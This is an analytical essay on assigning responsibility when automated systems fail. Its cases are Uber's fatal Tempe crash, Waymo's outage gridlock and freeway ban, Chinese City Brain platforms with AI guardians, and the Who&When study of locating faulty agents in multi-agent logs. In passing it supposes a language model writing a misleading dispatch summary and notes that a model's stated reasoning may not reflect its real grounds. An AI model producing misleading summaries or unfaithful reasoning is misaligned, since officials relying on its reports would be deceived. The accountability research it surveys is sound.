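The NTSB found that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails) as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing.

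Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing.

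The but-for test does not rank causes, so it cannot explain why the NTSB ranked the operator first. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls that ranking inexplicable, because the NTSB's own analysis showed that someone who had completed the route uneventfully dozens of times was bound to lose vigilance. The objection is strong, but it doesn't fully excuse Vasquez, the operator. She chose to start a television show before the drive, and the NTSB described her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, as deliberate.

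### What made the reconstruction possible

The investigators had several independent records of the trip. Uber's system logged each label, predicted path and planned movement, and other devices recorded the operator's face and everything on the tablet. Volvo's factory-fitted recorders stored the car's speed and movement around the impact, which let the NTSB check Uber's figures. Vasquez said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed that she had not. Police obtained the streaming records from the companies that held them.

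A record can also mislead. In Uber's dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights later, police and NTSB investigators returned to the road at the same hour with the same car. An officer driving it could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

Congress gave the NTSB the job of investigating transport accidents and issuing safety recommendations, and under its rules, investigations have no "adverse parties". The agency does not assign blame, and the law bars anyone from using its reports in a lawsuit for damages. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo were in the group that examined the software. Uber supplied a summary of the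 data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Volvo's recorders could confirm the car's speed but not how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the NTSB relied on Uber, the company under investigation, for that information. The rule on lawsuits also prevents a bereaved family from using the best available account of the crash to claim damages. And the report took 20 months, which is reasonable for investigating a death but far too slow for most decisions that cities automate.

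The investigation almost completely explained two of the four levels of cause, the input data and the design. The sensors had reported no faults, and Uber's engineers could explain why they had added the pause and switched off Volvo's automatic braking. At the level of authority, the report identifies the organisations responsible but not who at Uber decided to remove the second operator.

The causes of the crash are hardest to trace inside the model. The report lists every label the software gave Herzberg, but does not explain why the label kept changing between "vehicle" and "other". One passage says the software never recognised her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, while another attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Investigators did not need to settle this to make useful recommendations. Some wrong labels are inevitable, but engineers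 can design the rest of the system to cope with them, as Uber did after the crash.

### Who took the blame

The criminal case focused on the person in the driver's seat. The prosecutor for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. Polk (2019), Yavapai's county attorney, concluded in a one-page letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

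Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on her company phone and the television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued Uber was partly to blame because it had put her in the car alone.

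*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation at the expense of its nearest operator. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Press coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that should have stayed on. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge the operators relied on misled them.

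The concept fits Tempe only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island had false information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view and a working brake pedal, so she did have control, if only for a few seconds. But Uber had designed the software to rely on her in the situations it handled worst, and the software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. She also had no say in Uber's decisions to switch off Volvo's automatic braking and to remove the second operator from the car. She deserved some blame, but she alone received a criminal penalty, although the NTSB had found serious failings at Uber.

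### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning create a responsibility gap, because nobody can fully predict or control them. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this is only one of four gaps. Matthias's is a gap in culpability, where harm occurs but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain their own actions to others, for example when a doctor who used software cannot say why she reached a diagnosis. A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for example because a private contractor's data analysts now make the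 decision. The last is a gap in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. It arises when the people who design or use a system are unaware of that duty, or are unable or unwilling to meet it.

They also argue that the culpability gap existed before learning machines. The problem of many hands already produced it in bureaucracies and companies, and AI makes it worse by adding more participants and more opacity. They warn that unfilled gaps weaken people's incentive to prevent harm and may increase the desire for scapegoats. They propose "meaningful human control", which requires technology and the organisations around it to respond to the relevant human reasons and match what people are capable of. Under this standard, a company could not simply rely on a person in a test car to pay unbroken attention for hours.

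Others deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that holding others responsible covers several practices, which are flexible enough to deal with new machines. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts writers into sceptics like him, those who accept that gaps exist but aren't worried by them, and those who are worried.

The Tempe case gives little support to Matthias's view. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, that its software made mistakes and that operators used their phones. Nobody with the authority to act on this knowledge did enough, which is a gap in active responsibility. Tigard's view fits better, since people did find someone to punish, someone to pay compensation and someone to criticise. But people can still assign responsibility unfairly, which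 is the problem Elish describes.

### A power failure in San Francisco

A driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Some taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

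Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the power outage caused a surge and backlog of these requests, and that delayed replies added to the congestion. Its cars still got through 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights.

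Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reports that the company also acknowledged it had set up the confirmation procedure early in its service and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet. It began sending its cars information about power outages so they could proceed more decisively. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving, told Reuters, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." He and Missy Cummings, another expert in the field, said companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

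Long before the outage, San Francisco emergency officials and local politicians were angry that robotaxis repeatedly blocked first responders and snarled traffic, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The city cannot regulate the taxis on its streets because that power belongs to two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Waymo said it would coordinate with the mayor's administration on emergencies, which leaves the city relying on the company's cooperation.

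### Testing each cause of the blocked streets

The but-for test gives different answers depending on what needs explaining. San Francisco's traffic would probably have jammed even without any Waymo cars, since so many traffic lights were out. The outage, which Waymo emphasizes, therefore explains the jam, but it is only one of several reasons Waymo's cars stood in junctions.

| Contributor | If it had been different | Who could have changed it |
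|---|---|---|
| Substation fire | The lights would have stayed on, and few cars would have needed to ask | PG&E |
| Traffic lights without backup power | The same, at least at the junctions with backup | The city |
| Rule to ask for confirmation | Cars would have taken their turn without waiting for a reply, with some added risk | Waymo |
| Number of remote staff | With enough staff, cars would have paused only briefly | Waymo |
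| Size of the fleet | With fewer cars, there would have been fewer requests | Waymo and the state |
| Where cars wait | Cars waiting at the kerb would have left the junctions clear | Waymo |

Whether the confirmation rule, the staffing or the fleet size passes the test depends on numbers. A backlog forms when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them:

cars × dark signals each car reaches per hour × share of signals that prompt a request > requests staff can answer per hour.

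In an invented example, 500 cars each reach eight dark traffic signals an hour and ask for help at one in ten, making 400 requests an hour. Ten staff who take two minutes per request can answer 300 an hour, so the queue at first grows by 100 cars an hour. Halving the fleet, halving the share of signals that prompt a request, or doubling the staff would have prevented the backlog, so the fleet size, that share and the staffing level are each but-for causes.

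Now suppose that the cars send a request at one signal in five, which makes 800 requests an hour. Halving either the fleet or the share of signals that prompt a request leaves 400 an hour, but the staff can answer only 300. Doubling the staff raises that to 600, which is still short of 800. No single change lets the staff answer every request, but any two together do. Under the but-for test, none of the three factors was a cause, while Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

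Waymo could tell which of these cases is closer to the truth by counting the requests and the staff on duty and measuring how long each car waited. Outsiders had videos on social media, the utility's figures for the outage and Waymo's own account. Without the number of requests and the length of the delays, they can learn little about the cars that stopped from the company's total of 7,000 signals.

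California publishes some records on an online dashboard, which by 19 November listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026, 536 of them involving Waymo, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that these totals partly reflect the size of Waymo's fleet, and that its crash rate per mile is falling. The dashboard is of little use for understanding the outage, because a taxi can block a junction for an hour without crashing.

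An investigation like the one in Tempe could obtain the missing numbers and simulate the day with more staff or a different rule. But the NTSB opened its Tempe inquiry after a death, whereas the San Francisco outage caused smaller harms across a whole city. An independent body would need authority to investigate serious disruption as well as crashes, and companies would have to keep logs of requests and replies as carefully as Uber kept its sensor data.

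Waymo had good reason to expect that San Francisco, a city prone to earthquakes, would lose power someday. Its failure to adapt an old procedure to a much larger fleet looks like another example of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility. There is also a gap in their category of public accountability, because the officials whom residents can vote out had neither the records nor the authority to demand them.

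### California's freeway restriction

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It paused these rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall gave outsiders a record they lacked for the outage. In a report to federal regulators, the company described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones on freeways, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

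Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in other states.

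The DMV acted within a week. It could see that the company's earlier corrections had failed, even without a public reconstruction of what the software had perceived. The NTSB can explain a crash in detail but can only recommend changes, whereas the DMV can take cars off the road until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". It does not apply to city streets, where Waymo's taxis continue to run.

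## City Brain platforms in Hangzhou and Beijing

A City Brain is a platform that gathers data from many city departments, uses models to detect or predict trouble, and sends the results to officials who can act on them. One platform may cover traffic, flooding, crime and construction sites, so an error in one department's data can affect what another department does. In Chinese cities that have a City Brain, the government holds most of the records itself, but residents can't see them. In San Francisco, even city officials could not get the records that would have explained why driverless taxis blocked their streets.

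### From traffic lights to a language model

Hangzhou, in eastern China, began its City Brain in 2016 with Alibaba, a technology company headquartered in the city. The first version used footage from road cameras to adjust traffic signals. The city later added other services. City Brain 2.0 included a water surveillance system to help prevent floods, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance*.

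Version 3.0 followed on 31 March 2025 and introduced DeepSeek-R1, a language model from a Hangzhou company that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A virtual police officer guides residents through tasks such as household registration, and another assistant answers questions about medical insurance. A third gives online consultations on sleep disorders and had already served 1.8 million users. A separate system monitors geological surveys and warns of construction risks.

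The Hangzhou government does not specify which functions use DeepSeek-R1. An assistant that chats with residents needs a language model, but a system that monitors surveys may not, and an investigator would need different records for each. If a resident filled in the wrong form on the virtual officer's advice, the investigator would need the text of the conversation, whereas if a builder stopped work because of a risk alert, the investigator would need the readings behind it. The city also calls the new version "self-evolving", although the published DeepSeek-R1 model does not change while people use it. If engineers retrain or replace the model, an investigator would also need a record of when they did so.

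More than 500 Chinese cities are developing City Brains, according to Trinity College Dublin's *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance in real-world “city brain” project* (2025). In October 2025 the national government published a smart-city action plan that calls for the largest cities to have city-wide large AI models in service by the end of 2027. Some cities are also adding AI agents, language models that take actions through software. Guangzhou had 20 government AI agents in 2026 and planned to have 50 by the end of the year, according to Airport Technology's *From insight to action*, an article produced in partnership with the equipment maker Huawei. One, an office assistant, serves 26,000 public servants in 55 agencies.

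### One alert from sensor to street

A hypothetical alert shows how information about a cause can be lost as such a platform processes it. At six in the evening, a methane sensor under a manhole cover gives a high reading. Sensors of this type often give false alarms, so the platform estimates the odds of a real leak at 1 to 20. Then a resident phones the city's hotline to report a smell.

The platform combines the two pieces of evidence, a step that engineers call data fusion. One common method multiplies the odds by how much more likely the new evidence would be if there were a leak:

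new odds = old odds × (chance of the report with a leak ÷ chance of the report without one).

If a report of a smell is ten times as likely when there is a leak as when there isn't, it raises the odds of a leak from 1:20 to 10:20, a probability of 33 percent. But the hotline also forwards the call to the gas company, which enters it in its own system. The platform receives both entries, treats them as independent reports and multiplies the odds by ten twice. This raises them to 100:20, a probability of 83 percent.

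The platform then ranks its open alerts by multiplying each probability by the number of people nearby. With 300 people near the manhole, the leak scores 250. A loose panel on a building, with a 50 percent chance of falling and 400 people passing below, scores 200. Only one team is free, and it goes to the manhole, where it finds no gas. If the phone call about gas had been counted once, the leak would have scored 100 and the team would have gone to the building. If the panel falls on someone in the meantime, entering the call twice may well be a but-for cause of the injury.

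| Step | What happens | What the record may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The detector sends a high reading | The individual readings, if the device sends only an average |
| Data fusion | The platform adds two entries about a smell | That both entries came from one call |
| Prediction | The model puts the chance of a leak at 83 percent | The model version and the earlier estimates |
| Ranking | The leak scores 250 and the panel 200 | The alerts that ranked lower, and their scores at that moment |
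| Dispatch | The only free team goes to the manhole | Why there was no second team |
| Official | The duty officer approves the dispatch | What her screen showed and whether she could refuse |

The person hurt by the panel would find this especially hard to trace. The manhole has a complete file, from reading to approval, but the panel may have none because nobody sent a team to the building. An investigator would have to know that the two alerts had competed, and would need a copy of the whole list as it stood just after six.

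A language model at the end of the chain can make the cause even harder to trace. Given two entries, it might write in its summary for the duty officer that "several residents" had smelled gas, which would give the officer a false written reason to approve the dispatch. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer.

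The same platform could also make tracing easier. Departments keep separate logs, often with different clocks and different names for the same place. A City Brain could give the call a single reference number across both systems, which would prevent the double count and preserve the evidence.

### Cugurullo and Xu's study of Haidian

The best-known criticism of City Brains comes from a study of Haidian, a Beijing district of about three million people. In *When AIs become oracles*, Cugurullo and Xu (2025) present a theory of anticipatory governance, in which officials try to predict events and intervene before they happen. They combine it with a critical examination of the district's City Brain, which was still under development.

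Trinity College Dublin, where Federico Cugurullo works, reports that the Haidian platform takes in data from over 14,000 surveillance cameras and over 20,000 environmental sensors. The authorities use its predictions to manage environmental risks, traffic and public security. Before an expected natural disaster, they may reinforce riverbanks and improve drainage. They also send police officers to areas where the platform predicts crime. The predictions are 60 to 90 percent accurate.

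Cugurullo and Xu argue that City Brains use large language models to generate visions of the city's future, which policymakers then turn into policies. They warn that because nobody can fully understand these models, policymaking may lose its transparency and, with it, its accountability. They also fear that citizens will have less say as AI manages more of the city.

### What 60 to 90 percent accuracy could mean

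The meaning of the accuracy figures for police work depends on what the researchers or the district counted. Suppose the platform makes a prediction for each of 1,000 city blocks on one evening, and crimes will occur in 20 of them. If it is correct for 90 percent of the blocks with crime and 90 percent of those without, it flags 18 blocks correctly and 98 wrongly, so 16 percent of its warnings are correct. If it is correct for 60 percent of each group, it flags 12 blocks correctly and 392 wrongly, so 3 percent of its warnings are correct. A program that never predicted any crime would be correct for 98 percent of the blocks.

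"Accuracy" could instead mean the share of warnings that prove correct. If so, 60 to 90 percent would be remarkably good for predicting crime. Trinity College Dublin gives the range without defining accuracy or giving separate figures for the three areas.

Predictions are also hard to score when acting on them can change the outcome, which is true of crime but not of rainfall. If police patrol a block and no crime follows, either the warning was wrong or the patrol worked. More officers may also record offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which makes the warning look correct. To tell these possibilities apart, the district could leave a random selection of flagged blocks without extra patrols and compare them with the rest.

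Cugurullo overstates the risk of predictive policing in warning that any error means police will target an innocent person for a crime that never took place. Some errors are failures to predict a crime, and a patrol sent to the wrong street may not stop anyone. But officers who expect a crime may well treat the people they meet there with more suspicion, and those people would have no way to learn that the police came because of a prediction.

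### Does an unreadable model make policy unaccountable?

The claim about language models is harder to support than the one about prediction in general. Neither the abstract of *When AIs become oracles* nor the university's account identifies a Haidian function that ran on a language model. Cugurullo and Xu first published the paper in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A companion study by Xu, Cugurullo and colleagues (2025), *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in Anticipatory Urban Governance*, combines a database of Chinese cities' policy texts on AI with research on a City Brain in Beijing, and its journal identifier dates from 2023. Other Chinese language models existed by then, so Haidian may have used one for something. But engineers had for years used other kinds of models to recognise vehicles in camera footage, forecast floods and estimate where crime will occur.

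Outsiders could see policy documents, official announcements and displays. Trinity College Dublin's article includes Xu's photograph of a City Brain dashboard in an exhibition centre open to the public. A dashboard shows what the operator chooses to display, and a map of alerts looks much the same whether a language model or a simple threshold produced them.

| Level | What the public account of Haidian reveals | What a trace of one patrol would need |
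|---|---|---|
| Input data | The number of cameras and sensors | The readings and crime records behind the prediction |
| Model | A range of accuracy | The type and version of the model, and its output that day |
| Design | Three areas of use | What counted as a crime risk, and the threshold for sending officers |
| Authority | That police act on predictions | Who approved the patrol, and who could have cancelled it |

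The information missing from the right-hand column would still be missing if the model were a short formula. The police do not have to tell a resident why officers came to her street, and the model may also be unreadable. Either barrier would be enough to keep her from finding out, so removing only one would not help her. Cugurullo and Xu may be right that unreadable models threaten accountability, but a readable model alone would not restore it.

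Their argument is stronger for people inside the government. A district official can ask for the readings, the model version and the approval record, so secrecy is less of an obstacle. If she still can't say why the platform chose one street over another, the remaining obstacle is the model's complexity. She then couldn't justify her own decision to a court or a higher level of government. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in public accountability.

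How a prediction can be checked also depends on the action it leads to. A plan to reinforce a riverbank goes through surveys, a budget and a contract before work begins, and an engineer could check the need for it with a separate flood study, without using the City Brain. A patrol may begin within minutes, and after that evening only the record is left to inspect.

### The case for the platforms

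UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, gives a much more favourable account in its *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (2025), which covers AI in Chinese cities. According to UN-Habitat's summary, the report presents urban intelligence built on City Brains as an important force for changing how cities develop, describes how Chinese cities use it to grow while saving resources, and sets out a roadmap that others could follow.

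The report has close ties to the people who build these platforms, so it is better evidence of their goals than of the platforms' results. The Chinese edition, *未来城市顾问展望2025*, lists as its main author Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and proposed the City Brain. Contributors of case studies include Hangzhou's data bureau, its urban enforcement bureau and the telephone company China Mobile. A disclaimer says the conclusions do not necessarily reflect UN-Habitat's views. The case studies may still be accurate, and Wang and the Hangzhou agencies probably know more about City Brains than any outside researcher.

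Linking city departments seems sensible. When a water main bursts, the water company has to close a valve, the police have to divert traffic and the bus operator has to change its routes, and each can act sooner if all three learn of it at once. The Hangzhou government reports that its survey monitor has processed 1,743 projects and issued 2,434 risk alerts, or about 1.4 per project. These counts don't measure the system's benefit, and the government does not report how many alerts were correct, how many led anyone to change anything, or how often similar projects without the system had accidents. The city could measure the benefit by introducing such a system at randomly chosen sites first and comparing them with the rest.

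Hangzhou's announcement reports one outcome, a 30 percent cut in export costs, which it attributes to AI used by local companies in areas that include the regulation of chemical trade. It gives no baseline, and exporters' savings are weak evidence of how well the city handles floods or complaints. In Haidian, a congestion index fell by about 19 percent with the AI traffic lights at 19 junctions, Beijing Daily reported. Residents would be more likely to notice a change in congestion, though it concerns only one function.

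### Huawei's account of a typhoon in Shenzhen

Huawei offers the most detailed example of an agent used in an emergency. According to Airport Technology, Simon Zhou, a Huawei vice-president, told a company summit in Shanghai that Shenzhen's Longgang district had used an agent called Long Xiao Er to prepare for Typhoon Noul in July. The agent combined weather, sensor and public report data, analysed more than 740,000 images and identified over 900 abnormal incidents. Front-line staff received more than 2,800 early warnings. Zhou credits the agent with a fundamental shift from rescue after the event to prediction and automated response.

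These claims come from the seller and measure activity. The agent found about one incident in every 820 images. If it had misread one ordinary image in 1,000, it would have reported about 740 false incidents, so how many of the 900 were real depends on an error rate that the article does not give. The article also omits how many dangerous places the agent missed and how many warnings staff would have sent without it.

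After the storm, Longgang had patrol and response data and briefings to review. These records could help an investigator if they include the original images and warnings. If the agent wrote the briefings, reviewers would be judging its performance from events it had selected.

Zhou also described a completely autonomous procedure for detecting and dealing with unlicensed street traders in Shenzhen. This system acts against individuals, who may want to contest its decisions. A trader might have a licence that is missing from the database, or the camera might have mistaken a customer for a seller. The article does not explain what "dealing with" a trader involves or whom the trader could ask about a decision.

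### A human guardian for every AI employee

Shenzhen's Futian district introduced AI "employees" in early 2025 for office work such as drafting and checking documents and sending residents' complaints to the right department. The district treats them as assistants and assigns each one a human guardian, an official who supervises it and is responsible for its use, so there is someone to ask about its work.

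The word "guardian" comes from family life. Under China's Civil Code, a guardian is liable for harm that a child causes, but may owe less if they supervised the child properly. An AI employee is not a legal person, so the comparison does not by itself determine what its guardian would owe a resident. But it suggests that it would be reasonable to judge guardians by how well they supervise rather than by whether the software ever makes a mistake.

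Naming someone in advance improves on what happened in Louisville, where auditors could not establish who had decided to open the schools. It gives a court or a superior someone to summon. Because the guardian knows beforehand that she may have to explain herself, she should be more likely to ask for records while they still exist.

She may still have been unable to prevent a given mistake. Checking each of the 2,800 warnings that Huawei attributes to the Longgang agent would take one guardian 93 hours, at two minutes per warning. She could check a sample, but then she would be answering for how she monitors the agent, not for every warning it sends. Her control also depends on the vendor, who may replace the model overnight, and on the department head, who may give the agent new tasks. If she can't refuse these changes or switch the agent off, she may become what Elish calls a moral crumple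 zone.

Giving each agent its own guardian can also recreate the problem of many hands. In the gas alert, one agent might log calls, another merge reports and a third rank alerts. The first guardian could truthfully say that her agent logged the call correctly, and the third that his ranked the alerts by the approved formula. The second would have the most to explain, but she might reply that nobody told her the gas company forwarded the hotline's calls. Someone also has to be responsible for how the agents work together.

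A guardian could do the job properly if she had the authority to stop the agent, was told of every change to it, and could read its logs without asking the vendor. The city would also need a record of who was guardian and when, since the guardian may change between the agent's mistake and the complaint about it.

### The nine ministries' plan of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 China's housing ministry, its economic planning agency and seven other bodies published a set of opinions on "AI + urban governance". These bodies want cities to build landmark projects by 2030, along with "urban governance agents" that do not depend on foreign technology. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that the government will also choose pilot cities.

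Legal Daily's *我国将实施“人工智能+城市治理”行动* (2026) describes a system close to a City Brain for every service. Cities are to fit sensors to gas, water, drainage and heating networks and to bridges and tunnels, and send the data to a central platform. A three-dimensional model of the city will link each building to a single code. AI will help officials check applications, analyse police cases, simulate disasters and dispatch emergency supplies.

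The ministries want common data standards, a single inventory of city data and a system of trust that covers every stage of data sharing. These would help an investigator mainly by making input data easier to trace. With them in place, the platform in the invented example might have linked two entries to the same phone call. But knowing where a reading came from does not explain why a model gave it so much weight.

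On safety, the ministries call for assessments of specialised large models under national rules, a system for operators to file their algorithms with the authorities, and security reviews of important data and core models. They also want arrangements for ethics, risk monitoring and emergency response. Most of these measures apply to a system as a whole. A regulator can learn from a filing that a ranking algorithm exists and roughly how it works, but the person under the loose panel can't use it to find out why the team went elsewhere.

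The text that Legal Daily published does not require individual decisions to be logged or explained to residents, and it does not specify who is responsible for mistakes. Under it, local governments are to set up high-level bodies to promote the programme and count the results of valuable applications in the relevant evaluations. Officials may therefore have a clearer incentive to introduce an agent than to keep records that would reveal its errors. The ministries promise further rules, which could correct this imbalance.

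Other national measures may fill part of the gap. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies have issued a separate document on AI agents, and the State Council's 2026 work plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In November the National Data Administration published draft rules that could reduce or remove an AI company's liability if it has obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions, as reported in etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). That provision concerns harmful or unlawful output, such as breaches of privacy and copyright, while much of the draft covers how AI companies may use and pay for data. If courts applied the same idea to a city's vendors, companies would have reason to document their precautions. But if a vendor proved it had been careful, the city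 or a guardian might be held responsible for the harm instead.

A United Nations guide from the month before gives much more weight to responsibility. In it, UN-Habitat and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, advise city managers to ask who is accountable for a system's decisions and when to stop using it, according to IT-Online's *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (2026). The guide's four rules include keeping public decisions under meaningful human control and accepting that a city may responsibly decide not to use AI at all. The guide is only advice, whereas the Chinese ministries can press local governments to follow their plan.

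## Experiments on finding which AI agent caused a failure

In Shenzhen's Futian district, each AI agent has its own human guardian, so a resident with a complaint has to know which agent went wrong before she can find the official responsible for it. When several agents share a job, the one that visibly failed may have responded correctly to faulty information from another agent. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how well software can identify which agent caused a failure and when the error occurred.

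Each agent in such a team has its own written instructions and its own tools, such as a map search or a way to send text messages. An agent reads the messages so far, writes one of its own or uses a tool, and passes the result on. The log records, in order, what each agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned.

### A burst water main and four agents

In an invented example, water is coming up through Mill Street. Two mains run beneath the street, and main 9 has burst.

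| Step | Agent | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | Opens a case and notes that a caller, a retired water engineer, thinks main 7 has burst |
| 2 | Network | Finds mains 7 and 9 on the pipe map, names main 7 "because of the pressure drop", and lists valves A and B |
| 3 | Planner | Asks who will lose water if A and B close |
| 4 | Network | Lists 210 homes |
| 5 | Planner | Orders A and B closed and the 210 homes warned |
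| 6 | Dispatch | Sends a crew and texts the homes |
| 7 | Dispatch | Records the crew's report that both valves are closed and the water is still rising |
| 8 | Dispatch | Tells the crew to close valve C, which supplies the whole district |

A dialysis clinic then loses its water without warning. The visible error is at step 8, but the job went wrong at step 2. If the Network agent had named main 9, the crew would have closed the right valves, the water would have stopped, and nobody would have touched valve C.

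Step 8 passes the but-for test too. If the Dispatch agent had asked who depended on valve C, somebody could have warned the clinic. The city would want to repair both agents, but most researchers look for a single answer.

### How experts labelled 184 failures

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failed jobs from 127 teams of agents. The jobs were practical questions that required searching the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled all but one of the teams, and their logs had at most ten steps. The other team, Magentic-One, was built by hand and had logs of up to 130 steps.

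Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each failure, they named one agent, one step and a reason. They marked the labels they were unsure of, 15 to 30 percent depending on the expert, and discussed those until all three agreed. Then they checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. For a failure involving a web browser, an expert might have to visit the same websites to check whether the information was there.

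The experts were looking for the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define by a counterfactual. Let τ be the failed run and Z(τ) its result, 1 for failure and 0 for success. Replace the wrong action of agent i at step t with a correct one, and call the new run τ′. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. In the Mill Street case that is step 2, so the Dispatch agent is not identified as the cause, even though that agent cut off a clinic without checking. The rule is a convention for getting one answer per log and does not show that later agents behaved well.

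The definition is also loose because it keeps everything before step t the same but changes later actions so that they are correct. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive. If the Intake agent had misspelled the caller's name at step 1, correcting the spelling and then doing everything else properly would also have saved the clinic. The experts avoided such results by judging which mistakes were serious. Their labels are therefore careful opinions about what a correction would have changed, and a program that matched every label would have shown that it agreed with three experts.

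### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and asked it for the cause in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left, which would take three decisions for the Mill Street log.

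Averaging the paper's results over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the original question, gives these accuracies:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The method that best identified the agent responsible for a failure was not the one that best identified the step. The Mill Street example suggests why. A model reading the log step by step judges the choice of main 7 before it reaches the crew's report that the water is still rising, so it has little evidence that the choice was wrong. A model given the whole log has that report, but it must also pick one line out of many, which is harder in a long text. This all-at-once method was worse than guessing at identifying the step.

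Accuracy fell as logs grew longer. For logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. If an answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct, the all-at-once method succeeded in 43 percent of Magentic-One's failures. That would help an investigator with a 130-step log, who could start with eleven steps, but it would not help in Mill Street, where five steps either way covers most of the log.

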